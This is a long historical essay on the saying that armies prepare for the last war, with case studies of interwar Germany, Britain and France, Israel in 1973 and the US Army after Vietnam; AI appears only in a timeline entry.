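# Preparing for the last war: why armies misjudge new technology, and what this means for AI

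## What the saying claims and how it can be tested

Armies spend most of their time at peace, so they have to decide how to fight, what to buy and whom to promote with little direct evidence about the next war. The best-known criticism of these decisions is that generals always prepare for the last war. According to this saying, officers use their most recent war as the model for the next, and new technology then surprises them. The complaint spread beyond armies long ago, first to bankers and economists. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and laboratories are now writing rules and tests for systems that do not yet exist.

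### Where the saying comes from

The earliest known version of the saying dates from November 1919, a year after the First World War ended. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, found it in the work of Robert Blatchford, a British journalist, who wrote that the ordinary statesman or military man "always prepares for the last war". Over the next decade, writers made the same criticism of visiting European politicians, big fleets, naval experts and military correspondents. The first version in O'Toole's list to name generals is from 1930. The saying is often attributed to Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister in 1918, but the evidence is weak. Popik, in *Generals always fight the last war*, traces the attribution to a 1938 book, published nine years after Clemenceau died.

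*Did Churchill say generals are always prepared to fight the last war* reports that the phrase became popular around 1940 as an explanation of the Allied defeat in France and the Low Countries. The saying was already about twenty years old by then, and officers knew it. Popik quotes J. L. Schley, an American lieutenant colonel of engineers, who repeated it in a professional journal in 1929. People had thought of the danger before 1940, so ignorance of it does not explain the defeat.

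Soldiers reply that the gibe comes easily when politicians and the public have too often prepared for no war at all. Writers usually credit this reply to Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British and Indian reconquest of Burma from Japan. The attribution fits what Slim certainly wrote. Tabbernor (1998), in *General Slim's Failure and Success in Generalship at the Operational Level*, quotes a passage from near the end of Slim's memoir, *Defeat into Victory*, in which he says that preparing for war is expensive and burdensome, and that study is the one important part of it that costs little. Lyman (2023), in *From Victory to Defeat*, similarly argues that the British Army of 1939 was unready for a first-class European enemy because Britain had not prepared to fight one. From the outside, an army with good ideas but no money to carry them out looks much like an army with bad ideas.

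### Doctrine and how it changes

Doctrine is an armed force's official account of how it intends to fight, taught in its manuals and training. US Army planners at the start of the Second World War, for instance, assumed that American tanks would not fight enemy tanks. That job belonged to "tank destroyers", lightly armoured vehicles with powerful guns. According to War on the Rocks, the role that planners gave the armoured divisions determined what equipment the army asked for, so a mistake in doctrine could lead it to ask for the wrong equipment.

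Doctrinal lag is the gap between how a force plans to fight and what current weapons and opponents require. It can occur without a new weapon, and Burma in early 1942 is a small example. One of the two British-led divisions there was trained and equipped for the desert, and both depended on wheeled transport, which tied them to the roads. Japanese units held them in front, went round through the jungle and blocked the road behind them. Tabbernor notes that the manoeuvre was not new, yet the defenders had no satisfactory answer to it.

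A military innovation is a major change in how a force is organised and fights, usually made in peacetime. *Fixed, Determined, Inviolable*, a study of military culture from the Australian Army's research centre, gives the development of carrier-based aviation between the world wars as a typical case. The term does not imply improvement, and some innovations have left forces weaker.

Wartime adaptation is change made during a war in response to combat results. The US Army and Marine Corps issued a new manual on fighting insurgents in December 2006. In 2007, American commanders in Iraq, who had previously concentrated on training Iraqi forces, moved troops into the neighbourhoods to protect the population. In *The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings*, Hoffman (2009) considers this a real but late adaptation, because he thinks the same principles should have guided the campaign from 2004.

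### Three errors under one name

The saying conflates three different mistakes. An army can copy its last war, ignore what that war taught, or have a wrong idea of the next war that may have little to do with any past war. Critics switch between them without noticing, as they have with the American war in Iraq. US forces destroyed the Iraqi army in a few weeks in 2003 but were then badly unprepared for the occupation and insurgency, and writers have blamed each of the three mistakes for that failure.

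*The Rise of Gulf War Paradigm 2.0* (2014) argues that the armed forces neglected what comes after an invasion because they were copying the kind of war they had fought so successfully against Iraq in 1991. Hoffman argues instead that the army deliberately threw away its experience of Vietnam and reshaped itself only for major conventional war. He quotes John Nagl, a counterinsurgency specialist, as saying that most army officers in 2003 knew more about the American Civil War than about fighting insurgents. Williamson Murray, a historian of military change, thinks armies normally ignore their past experience, and he calls the saying a myth in a passage reproduced in Woodford's *The Uncongenial Lessons of Past Conflicts* (2016).

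Echevarria (2011) argues in *Anticipating Contemporary War* that American planners in the 1990s had a wrong picture of future war. They believed that precision weapons and computer networks were bringing about a "revolution in military affairs", and they worked out its consequences in workshops and war games that, by his account, allowed little rigorous analysis. They based the resulting concepts on the assumptions that speed and precision could replace large numbers of troops, that planners could quantify human resistance, and that good enough information would nearly remove the need to guard against surprise. Terriff (2014), in *The Past as Future*, reports that critics have made the same complaint, that the army's vision of future war left it ill-prepared for Iraq and Afghanistan.

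These readings overlap. An army pleased with 1991 and unwilling to think about Vietnam would find a theory of quick, precise, high-technology war attractive. But the readings call for different remedies. An army that copies its last war should give recent experience less weight, while one that ignores that war should give it more. An army with a wrong picture of future war should test its forecasts harder and keep the means to change course, and studying more history may or may not help with that. The advice conflicted in practice. *Forget the lessons of Iraq*, published in the Armed Forces Journal in January 2009, warned that enthusiasts were drawing the wrong lessons from Iraq and changing the military in troubling ways. Four months later, Hoffman worried that the changes would not last.

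Reacting strongly against the last war can constrain an army as much as copying it. The defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, quoted in CSBA's *US Must Overcome 'Hubris' And Prepare For Surprise*, says the British and French were so intent on not repeating the trenches that the mobile war of 1940 caught them by surprise. Copying can also be sensible. In the long age of black powder and sail, weapons barely changed, and American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One* points out that the lessons of one war probably stayed good for the next. Napoleon beat opponents who relied on those lessons, but commanders like him are rare. So criticism of an army for copying the last war is justified only where something that matters, such as the weapons, the enemy or the purpose of the war, has changed since.

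The saying also assumes that everyone agrees on what the last war was like. Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who had commanded the British armies in France, warned in a despatch that The London Gazette (1919) printed five months after the armistice that to explain the victory by any single phase of the fighting was to "risk the formation of unsound doctrines". He had an interest in saying so, because treating the war as one continuous battle made the terrible offensives of 1916 and 1917 part of the success of 1918. But he was right that an officer who had learned from 1916 and one who had learned from the war's last hundred days could both prepare for "the last war" and want quite different armies.

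### Citino's argument

The military historian Robert Citino puts nearly all the weight on the wrong picture. In a column for HistoryNet in late 2009 he accepted that all armies get ready to fight the last war in some sense, and thought it unavoidable. The damage comes, he argued, when they train for a mistaken idea of the next one. His evidence is a tour of the armies of the Second World War:

- The Americans had their tank destroyers, which nobody else copied and which they dropped after the war.
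- The British favoured light tanks and small independent columns that could not stand up to heavy combat.
- The French planned a tightly controlled "methodical battle" and got a contest of movement.
- Soviet planners had a well-formulated and ambitious doctrine of "deep battle", meaning an advance far into the enemy's rear, and their army then spent most of two campaigning seasons moving backwards.
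- The Japanese trusted fighting spirit to make up for inferior equipment, and died in staggering numbers.
- The Germans, whom people usually credit with getting it right, built an army for short campaigns and found themselves in a global war of attrition.

This argument is a useful correction to the saying, because several of these armies went wrong by inventing something new, such as tank destroyers, which nobody had used in the last war. But it applies a little too broadly. If every army had a mistaken picture of the coming war, that can't explain why some won and others lost, and any forecast of a war will be wrong in some detail. The size of the mistake and the time taken to correct it could explain the difference.

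Michael Howard, a British historian, had made the same point in a 1974 lecture. He was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on, they had got it wrong. He said that what mattered was their "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives", and he gave peacetime study the modest job of keeping doctrine from being too badly wrong. Echevarria, who quotes the passage, complains that American planners in the 1990s adopted that modest aim as their slogan and forgot about the capacity to correct mistakes. *Military Adaptation in War* (Murray, 2009) suggests that this capacity is rare, since most forces try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and change only after great losses.

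### Why famous defeats are poor evidence

People remember the cases that ended badly. *Military Misfortunes* (1990), an influential book by Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, sorts military failures into failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt. It examines five cases, including Gallipoli in 1915, France in 1940 and the surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Because all five are failures, the book can show how a disaster unfolded inside an organisation, but not whether armies with the same faults also won. We would need to know that before blaming the faults for the defeats.

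Forecasts are also remembered selectively. *Fighting the Last War* (2025), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reviews the weapons that were supposed to make the battleship obsolete. The ram came first and mostly endangered friendly ships. Torpedoes and submarines forced navies to change their plans but didn't displace the battleship. Aircraft did, after several decades. The story of the airmen is well known because they were eventually proved right, while the people who made similar predictions about the ram have been forgotten. The post's examples are as selective as those of its opponents, so they don't establish how often either side was right. They do show that the usual anecdotes leave out most of the wrong predictions.

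Hindsight adds a second distortion. *Generals are always fighting the last war* (Goranson, 2007) quotes a Washington Post writer who in 1936 praised the Polish banker Ivan Bloch for foreseeing trench warfare "with uncanny accuracy" and scolded the general staffs for ignoring him. By then the First World War had shown that Bloch was right about the trenches. A staff officer in 1900 did not have that evidence, and many other books made different predictions. The historian Brian McAllister Linn came to the same view after reading nearly every report and speech he could find on how the peacetime US Army imagined future war. Kirkus Reviews' summary of his book *The Echo of Battle* says he found that we recognise the rare accurate prediction only afterwards. *Military doctrine and planning in the interwar era* (2012) extends the objection to the way historians commonly treat the years 1919 to 1939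 as preparation for the Second World War and judge each army by how well it prepared. The armies of the 1920s were not preparing for that particular war, and politics, economics and culture shaped their doctrine as much as theory and weapons did.

The cause of a defeat can also be hard to identify. In a review essay also called *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historian Robert Doughty criticized Cohen and Gooch's account of Korea, where Chinese forces routed much of the US Eighth Army in late 1950 while the 1st Marine Division withdrew in good order. Cohen and Gooch credited the Marines' attention to basic skills. Doughty replied that the Marines were also fresh and nearly at full strength, with supply ships and a port close by, while months of heavy fighting had drained the army units. Slim blamed the defeat in Burma on poor training and bad intelligence, but also on the lack of any clear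 order from above. Nobody told the commanders whether to fight for Burma to the end or withdraw slowly to cover India. Better jungle doctrine would have helped, but it would not have supplied that order. The Soviet retreats of 1941 and 1942 show that even an ambitious and carefully developed doctrine does not protect an army that cannot yet carry it out.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to count successes as well as failures, including cases where an army kept an old weapon and was right to. It also has to judge people on what they could have known at the time. Billy Mitchell, the American airman, claimed in 1920 that aircraft had already made the battleship obsolete. Naval Gazing argues that a navy which believed him would have been in serious trouble had war come in 1925, however good the idea looked twenty years later. A forecaster can be right about the direction of change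 but wrong about the date, and budgets depend on the date. A British parliamentary sub-committee reasoned this way in 1936 about proposals to stop building battleships. It concluded that keeping the ships would waste money if the critics were right, but giving them up could lose the Empire if they were wrong. Its estimate is open to dispute, but "fighting the last war" is a poor description of an argument about risk.

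The most informative evidence comes from comparing opponents who faced the same technology. Britain and Germany both left the First World War with experience of tanks, aircraft and massed artillery. According to Aspects of History's review of Richard Dannatt and Robert Lyman's *Victory to Defeat*, twenty years later the Germans had absorbed the lessons of 1918 and the British had forgotten them. A comparison like this rules out the excuse that the technology was too new for anyone to understand. It does not settle whether the generals or the politicians were at fault, because the British Army also had to police an empire and the government was reluctant to send it to the Continent. Slim's objection therefore has to be checked against each case separately.

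Defined this way, the saying can be tested. If it is true, armies that kept most closely to the methods of their last war should have done worse than rivals with similar weapons and resources, and the gap should have been widest where weapons had changed most.

### Timeline, 1871 to 2026

The long peace before 1914 may be a better parallel for the present than the two world wars, which dominate the argument. Murray suggested this in a 2002 paper that treats 1872 to 1914 as an interwar period.

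| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1871 | The Franco-Prussian War ends in German victory; more than forty years without a war between the western European powers follow. |
| 1904–05 | Japan defeats Russia in Manchuria while foreign officers observe trenches, machine guns and modern artillery at work. |
| 1914–18 | First World War. Tanks first appear in battle in 1916. |
| 1919–39 | Interwar period. Armed forces develop tank divisions, bomber fleets and aircraft carriers. |
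| 1939–45 | Second World War. Germany defeats France in six weeks in 1940. |
| 1950–53 | Korean War. |
| 1957 | A British defence White Paper argues that missiles are making manned aircraft obsolescent. |
| 1965–73 | US combat troops fight in Vietnam. |
| 1973 | Egypt and Syria surprise Israel. |
| 1991 | A US-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait. |
| 2001–21 | The United States and its allies fight in Afghanistan and, from 2003, in Iraq. |
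| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. |
| 2022 | Russia launches its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February. OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT in November. |
| 2024–26 | The European Union adopts the AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages; some still lie ahead in 2026. |

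## What armies learn from their own last war

An army has to do more than fight a war to learn from it. Its officers come home with different experiences from different fronts, and most of what they know leaves with them when they retire. For any of it to change how the army fights, someone senior has to ask for it, and he chooses both the people and the questions. He or his successor then decides who may read the answers. Other officers then have to rewrite the manuals, and units need time, money and equipment to practise the new methods. The effort can fail at any of these points. An army that studied its last war carefully but never trained on the results may fight no better than one that never studied it.

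### Murray's objection

Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, calls it a myth that armies prepare for the last war. He thinks most armies never study that war at all, and the few that do tend to examine only what agrees with their existing views. He counts just two major efforts to study the First World War, one by the German army and the other by the headquarters of General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France.

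The best examples in Murray's *Thinking about Innovation* (2001) are of knowledge that a service had and then lost. By the summer of 1918, the Royal Navy had worked out how to protect merchant ships from submarines, using convoys, trained escort groups and aircraft that could hunt at night with searchlights. Murray writes that it had virtually none of this in September 1939. That is a little harsh, since the Admiralty was running convoys again within weeks, but it was badly short of escorts and aircraft. The Royal Air Force, for its part, openly rejected the First World War's evidence that bombers struggle to hit their targets even by day and in good weather. In 1941 an official report found that barely a third of its bombers could hit within five miles of their targets.

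Murray claims that armies seldom study their last war and that they keep only what suits them. The evidence for the second claim is much better. His count of two studies leaves out a British committee that he describes elsewhere. It also leaves out a 1919 French headquarters study that, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, recommended using tanks independently of the infantry.

### Germany's fifty-seven committees

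Hans von Seeckt commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926. The Treaty of Versailles had cut it to 100,000 men, abolished its General Staff and forbidden it tanks, aircraft and heavy artillery. One of his first steps was to set up 57 committees to study the war. He wanted them to start at once, "while the impressions won on the battlefield are still fresh" and while experienced officers still held senior posts. He gave them four questions:

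- What situations had arisen in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
- How well had the army's prewar views worked in those situations?
- What guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons?
- Which problems raised by the war still had no solution?

These questions required a committee to judge the army's own prewar doctrine and list what the army still could not do, so they were hard to answer with praise.

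The committees had good material to study, such as the German offensive of March 1918. After a short, intense bombardment, small groups of picked troops broke through the British lines by going round the strongpoints, and caused havoc in the rear. The offensive slowed as the Germans lost their best-trained men. The committees concluded from cases like this that an attack should depend on movement and on junior leaders who decide for themselves. According to Murray, that understanding shaped the field regulations of 1923 and the main manual of the early 1930s, *Truppenführung*. It grew into a doctrine of combined arms, in which infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft cover one another's weaknesses. For instance, tanks can deal with the machine guns that stop infantry, but they need infantry and artillery to deal with anti-tank guns. The army had fielded few tanks in the war, so it learned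 about them by watching British manoeuvres and exercising with the Red Army. By 1929 it was training tank formations to operate independently of slower infantry.

Even the German army, Murray's model of an army that learned, learned selectively. Its studies concentrated on German successes, as 1914-1918-online points out. Seeckt concluded that a small professional force could move fast enough to beat larger conscript armies before they had mobilised. That conclusion suited an army that the treaty had kept small and officers who had long preferred professionals to conscripts.

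The larger omission was strategy. Murray notes that the Germans had no interest in the strategic lessons of the war and repeated almost every mistake. Seeckt's four questions allowed for strategy, but the answers dealt only with the battlefield. Germany had lost in 1918 to a coalition with more men, ships and factories, and by the end of 1941 it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Its army had prepared to fight in Central Europe and had neither the supply system nor the intelligence service for a war that stretched from the Arctic to North Africa.

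The committees also did not lead directly to the victory over France in 1940. German officers kept arguing through the 1930s, and most expected a long war that would need the whole of society behind it. When Hitler attacked before the country was ready for such a war, the army improvised, drawing on its experience of 1917 and 1918. Some of its staff did not think they had seen a revolution in warfare. General Erich Marcks, who soon afterwards drafted the first plan to invade the Soviet Union, wrote in his diary in June 1940 that the main reason for the victory was the ideological motivation of the German soldier.

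### Britain and the Kirke Committee

The British Army did not appoint a committee on the lessons of the First World War until 1932, fourteen years after the armistice. The Chief of the Imperial General Staff, the army's professional head, told the committee, chaired by General Sir Walter Kirke, to study the official accounts and report whether the manuals and training were applying the lessons correctly. *Interwar*, a chapter from a history of the British and Commonwealth armies in the Second World War, shows that army spending fell to its interwar low of £35.9 million in 1932/3.

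The committee's findings resembled the German ones. It concluded that an army could regain mobility on the battlefield only by using all its arms together to produce superior firepower, and that a commander should be able to carry on with his own resources after a simple spoken order giving his superior's object and general plan. The committee also looked beyond tactics. *Lessons of the war on the Western Front, 1915-1916* (1932), a 45-page typed report in Kirke's papers, also covers readiness for war, organisation, equipment, administration and training.

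By Murray's account, the committee's report was very critical of the army's wartime performance. A new chief, Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, suppressed it and ordered a far more favourable study for officers to read instead. Murray concludes that the army never found out what had gone wrong, and that nobody began to fix the problems until Bernard Montgomery took over the Eighth Army in Egypt in 1942.

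David French, a historian at University College London, disagrees. His *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932* (2001) finds that British doctrine developed continuously through the 1920s. The general staff gave up the doctrine of 1914, which had relied on large numbers of men, and put machinery at the centre of its thinking. It had already written the lessons of the First World War into the manuals, so it did not need Kirke's report to learn them. *Interwar* supports him, noting that Britain issued four editions of its main manual, the Field Service Regulations, between the wars, while Germany and France issued two each of theirs. All four British editions required the arms to work closely together. The volumes of 1935 and 1936 also instructed commanders to set their subordinates a task and leave them free to choose the method, much as Kirke's committee had recommended,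 even though its report had been suppressed.

But French adds that the general staff never got the whole army to understand its doctrine in the same way. A doctrine that leaves decisions to subordinates depends on their thinking alike, which they learn by training together. *Interwar* counts only two British exercises between the wars at the level of a corps, a force of several divisions. The Germans held such exercises every year from 1926, and their manoeuvres of September 1937 used 159,000 troops and 800 tanks. None of the British officers who commanded major formations in 1939 and 1940 had commanded one on manoeuvres. Part-time Territorial soldiers practised even less. They had four weekend camps and one fortnight of training a year, and rarely did combined-arms work even in the fortnight.

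The British army's organisation made things worse. A German brigade commander controlled eight artillery pieces of his own, whereas a British one had to ask his division for support, and how quickly he got it depended on his communications. British battalions had to serve in deserts, in jungles and on the mountain frontier of India as well as in Europe, so they carried only what they would need everywhere, and higher headquarters kept the tanks and heavier guns. This was sensible for an imperial army, but against Germany it left officers trying to combine arms that they did not command.

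Even the written doctrine eventually deteriorated. Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, considers British tank doctrine coherent and innovative until 1935. That year the army suppressed a new manual, *Tank Training*, and it later stopped coordinating its manuals and issued various training pamphlets instead.

The British also arguably learned from 1918 too faithfully. They won that year through careful coordination and limited objectives, after repeatedly taking heavy casualties when they tried to exploit an early success. According to 1914-1918-online, this experience discouraged officers from letting tanks run ahead of the infantry and guns. That fits the saying much better than it fits Murray's version. Money and the policing of the empire also counted against massed tanks.

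Politicians and the public learned from the trenches to avoid another war like that one. *The British Armed Forces, 1918–39* (Bond and Murray, 2012) argues that memories of the last war so dominated both groups in the later 1930s that rearmament came late, and that the government held it down especially for the army. Even if officers had learned everything in Kirke's report, the army would still have had too few trained divisions.

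Murray's claim that armies rarely study their last war is wrong about Britain, at least in its written doctrine. His claim that they study it selectively holds up well, since Montgomery-Massingberd replaced an unwelcome report with a flattering one and even the Germans dwelt on what had gone right. But suppressing the report mattered less than Murray suggests, because its ideas got into the manuals anyway and the failure came later, in training and organisation. French's evidence is also limited. Archives preserve manuals but little about the everyday habits of battalions, so historians can more easily show that an army wrote a lesson down than that it learned it.

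### Israel, 1967 to 1973

The saying fits Israel better than either of these armies. In six days in June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and lost 983 dead. In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a study for the US Army's staff college, Gawrych attributes the victory to excellent intelligence, an air force that destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and armoured brigades that crossed Sinai with little or no infantry. Israel then invested further in what had worked. The air force grew from 275 combat aircraft to 432 by the summer of 1972, and by 1973 it was taking more than half the defence budget. The general staff converted some infantry brigades to armour and left mechanised infantry to mop up behind the tanks. It neglected the artillery and expected aircraft to provide any fire support the tanks needed.

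These choices depended on what Egypt would do. The head of military intelligence promised 48 hours' warning of an attack, and every war plan relied on that warning. Senior officers also believed that Egypt would not start a major war until its air force could challenge Israel's. They were right that it could not yet do so. The Egyptians agreed, so President Anwar Sadat chose a war that did not require it. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank, protected by guided anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. Infantry with Soviet guided anti-tank missiles would wait there for the Israeli tanks. Sadat wanted to inflict enough casualties to shake Israel's faith that its army could hold the Sinai indefinitely, and to draw in the United States. He did not expect to destroy the Israeli army.

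Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and the promised warning did not come in time. Israeli doctrine called for a rapid counterattack into enemy territory. On 8 October Major General Avraham Adan was to attack southwards along the canal with an armoured division of 183 tanks. He meant to stay at least three kilometres from the water to avoid the Egyptian anti-tank weapons. His superior, Shmuel Gonen, changed the plan shortly after midnight and began to expect an Egyptian collapse. Gonen held one brigade back in the north, and another was still on its way. The leading brigade took the wrong road, missed the Egyptian flank and had to attack head-on, without artillery, aircraft or armoured infantry.

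By 11 a.m. the division's attack had shrunk to a single battalion of about 25 tanks. The battalion got within 800 metres of the canal, then lost 18 tanks within minutes. Another battalion of 25 charged in the afternoon and also lost 18. Adan ended the day with about 100 working tanks. That evening the air force reported that it had lost 44 aircraft in 54 hours, roughly a tenth of its strength the year before, and that at that rate it would reach its danger line within days. Gonen said, "It's not the Egyptian Army of 1967."

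The missiles explain only part of this. Israeli commanders also misread the map, lost radio contact and argued over who should protect whose flank. Adan knew about the new weapons and had planned his route to avoid them. But he lacked the infantry and artillery to suppress them, because the army had come to believe over six years that tanks could manage without that support. He later described himself and his fellow commanders as "prisoners of our own doctrine".

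The Israeli army recovered quickly. After midnight on 9 October the chief of staff, David Elazar, suspended attacks in Sinai for at least a day so that the army could concentrate on Syria and reorganise. On 14 October the Egyptians advanced beyond their missile cover and lost more than 200 tanks. Ariel Sharon's division began crossing the canal on the night of the 15th. Israeli troops then overran missile batteries, which let the air force operate again, and by the ceasefire they had cut off one of Egypt's two armies on the east bank. The army had prepared for its last war but still won this one, partly through skills that had served it well in 1967, such as quick armoured movement and commanders' use of their own judgement. More than 2,500 of its soldiers died. Ofer Israeli, writing for the Middle East Policy Council, says Israel unquestionably won militarily, yet many Israelis regard the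 war as a failure.

### The US Army after Vietnam

The US Army lost its war and reacted in almost the opposite way. After Vietnam it turned back to Europe, and its main manual of 1976 was about stopping a Soviet armoured attack on West Germany. It had good reason to do this, because the Soviet army was a greater danger to the United States than any guerrilla force, and a defeat in Germany would have been much worse than the one in Vietnam. But the army also let its knowledge of counterinsurgency lapse, which the new priorities did not require, and this is why Hoffman accuses it of throwing the experience away.

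Murray reads the same years more generously. He thinks the junior and middle-ranking officers who survived Vietnam came home with a strong sense of how uncertain and confused war is, and that much of the military's development between 1975 and 1990 reflected it. The two accounts are compatible, since these officers could learn from Vietnam that training must be hard and realistic and still want to avoid another war like it. In 1991 the army they had rebuilt defeated Iraq in a ground campaign of about 100 hours.

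Gawrych warned in 1996 that victory in the Gulf War had raised American expectations of quick and easy success, as victory in 1967 had done in Israel. He quotes the US Army's chief of staff, who in 1992 had made "decisive victory" the standard for the force. Few of the generals and admirals still serving in 2001 had fought in Vietnam, and Murray feared that a long peace would produce planners who assumed that an enemy could not interfere with their operations.

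The insurgents in Iraq, like Sadat, avoided the kind of war their opponent fought best. The American army took nearly four years from the invasion of March 2003 to produce the new counterinsurgency manual, whereas the Israelis had begun to correct their mistakes within a day of 8 October. Part of the reason is that a commander who loses a tank battalion can see by nightfall that his method has failed, while an insurgency can worsen for months as each patrol reports success. But the Americans were also relearning much that their army had once known. Woodford records that by 2015 Lieutenant General H. R. McMaster was citing Murray's passage about the "uncongenial lessons" of past wars in an essay on how the army should think about the next war.

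### Whether losers learn more than winners

Soldiers often say that defeat teaches more than victory. In his foreword to Gawrych's study, Colonel Jerry Morelock writes that forces that have just suffered a costly defeat are often readier to reform than forces that have won decisively. His examples are France after 1763, Egypt after 1967 and the US Army after Vietnam. He allows that a winner's reluctance to change is sometimes exactly right.

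These cases support him only up to a point. Germany and the United States reformed after losing, Israel built more of what had won in 1967, and Britain wrote good doctrine without training the army to use it. But an army can be ready to reform without understanding why it lost. The Germans improved their already good tactics and left their disastrous strategy unchanged. After Vietnam, the Americans prepared for a war against Soviet tanks. As Murray would predict, officers in both armies worked hardest on the subjects they liked most.

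Egypt is a better example for Morelock, because Sadat's plan began from the actual cause of the 1967 defeat, Israel's command of the air. Most of his generals had not drawn that lesson. At a meeting in January 1972, they wanted to wait until Egypt could fight for the whole of Sinai. The war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, asked for 250,000 better-trained troops and stressed that the air force could not yet compete, so in effect he wanted to fight the last war again with a stronger army. Sadat dismissed him that October for political reasons, because neither public opinion nor the economy would allow Egypt to wait five or ten years. Within eight months the army was ready for a limited war.

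Armies seem to learn most from a defeat when their leaders cannot blame somebody else or present it as a victory. Egypt lost to Israel in 1956 and lost far more heavily in 1967. President Nasser had emerged from the first war a hero because American pressure made Britain, France and Israel withdraw, so nothing forced his army to ask why it had been beaten in the field. Many German officers blamed civilians at home for the defeat of 1918, so they too could avoid examining their own strategy.

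Another possible explanation, besides defeat, is having a definite opponent. Murray argues that armed forces between the wars innovated more coherently when they had one, and losers often do. Germany had Polish, Czech and French armies on its borders. Britain had won, and in August 1919 its Cabinet told the forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The US Navy was also on the winning side in 1918, but it planned against Japan and developed carrier aviation well. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, though Israel shows that a known enemy is not enough. It had fought Egypt three times since 1948 and could see Egyptian troops across the canal, and its generals still expected them to fight as they had in 1967.

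## France from 1919 to 1940

People who say that armies prepare for the last war usually have the fall of France in mind. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Almost nobody had expected this. In 1938, Winston Churchill called the French army "the most perfectly trained and faithful mobile force in Europe" (quoted in Doughty 2012, *The French Armed Forces, 1918–40*). The head of the British Army worried about France's air force but saw little wrong with its army. Most of the decisions that led to the defeat looked reasonable at the time.

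### A smaller country that needed allies

France won the First World War but lost 1.3 million men, and Germany occupied ten of its most productive departments during the fighting, according to Porch (2022) in *France in the Age of Total War*. After the war, France still had only half of Germany's population and a third of its industry, according to Gunsburg in *The Battle of Gembloux, 14–15 May 1940*. French births had also fallen during the war. Ng, in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, estimates that, as a result, the number of men reaching military age each year between 1936 and 1940 was about half what it should have been.

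French planners concluded that they could not win a short war. They meant to hold the Germans for at least two years while France and its allies grew stronger, and then attack. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, points out that they planned the defence but gave little thought to the offensive that was supposed to win the war.

The strategy depended on allies, and France had trouble finding strong ones. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia could not balance Germany, and the Poles and Czechs were quarrelling over territory. Belgium gave up its alliance with France after German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. Britain began to seriously consider preparing an army to fight on the continent only in early 1939. By the time war came, General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, wanted every British, Belgian and Dutch division he could get.

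### An army of reservists

France cut compulsory military service from three years to two in 1921, to eighteen months in 1923 and to one year in 1928, according to Doughty's *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. Parliament did not restore two-year service until 1935. After their service, men stayed in the reserve until they were 48. The peacetime army came to exist largely for training rather than fighting, and French law described it that way. Its professional soldiers taught recruits, staffed the headquarters and guarded the frontier while everyone else mobilised.

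Voters wanted shorter military service, and many politicians also believed in it. The idea of the "nation in arms", which went back to the Revolution, was that citizens would rise to defend their country. The left trusted conscripts because they were unlikely to overthrow the Republic or let a government start an aggressive war. It distrusted professional soldiers, and could point out that Napoleon III's professional army had lost the war of 1870.

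During the Rhineland crisis, Gamelin told the government that any military response would require total mobilisation. Porch thinks he said this because he did not want to act, and neither the ministers nor the public wanted him to. But because the army depended so heavily on reservists, the government did have few options between doing nothing and total mobilisation.

In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a professional army of 100,000 volunteers, ready to attack as soon as war broke out. It would have six divisions, each with a brigade of tanks, one of infantry and one of artillery. Doughty argues that de Gaulle hurt his cause by tying tanks to professional soldiers, because politicians then argued about the danger such an army posed to the Republic instead of the merits of large tank formations. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, considered a fast-moving professional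 army a "menace to peace". But after he became prime minister in 1936, he funded a great many tanks. His government approved an arms programme of 14 billion francs, and his successors spent more.

### How methodical battle worked

Methodical battle was the French doctrine of centrally controlled advances in short stages behind massed artillery. The gunners first shelled a shallow strip of ground. The infantry then moved into it with tanks in support and stopped at a line that commanders had fixed beforehand. The infantry waited there until the gunners were ready to shell the next strip, which sometimes required moving the guns forward. The procedure was slow, but it kept the infantry from advancing beyond its artillery support, as it had in 1914, when many French soldiers died as a result.

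In defence, the army tried to hold an unbroken front several positions deep. If the enemy broke in, reserves moved across their path to seal the gap. Only then did the reserves counterattack, with artillery support that took time to arrange.

Passmore's *Au contact* (2026) traces this doctrine to a 1921 manual. It reflected the views of Philippe Pétain, who had taken command of the French armies in 1917 after a failed offensive and widespread mutinies. The doctrine had worked in 1918, when German assault troops exhausted themselves against French defences in depth and ordinary French units then helped to win the war.

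It also seemed to suit reservists. In 1925, the high command consulted eight corps commanders about splitting infantry platoons into small groups, each led by a sergeant or corporal. Five objected that reserve sergeants and corporals were not capable of leading them. The army kept the groups but forbade them to improvise.

French officers could see the drawbacks. A new manual in 1936 still called for careful preparation before attacks on solid fronts, but against weaker ones it said that "sudden and brutal action is more important than minute preparation". Captains and lieutenants argued in the infantry's journal for more freedom, and revised infantry manuals of 1938 and 1939 gave them some. The doctrine had changed since 1918, but the new manuals came late. A man who did his year of service in 1930 and returned to his unit in 1939 had trained under the old ones.

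### What the Maginot Line was for

The Maginot Line was a system of underground forts and smaller works along the frontier with Germany. It was meant to stop a sudden invasion while the reservists mobilised, and to let a modest number of troops hold the frontier so that the best divisions could go elsewhere. It was also meant to push a German attack north into Belgium, where France expected to fight alongside allies and away from its own industry. French planners therefore expected the Germans to go round the Line, though people often mock it because the Germans did so.

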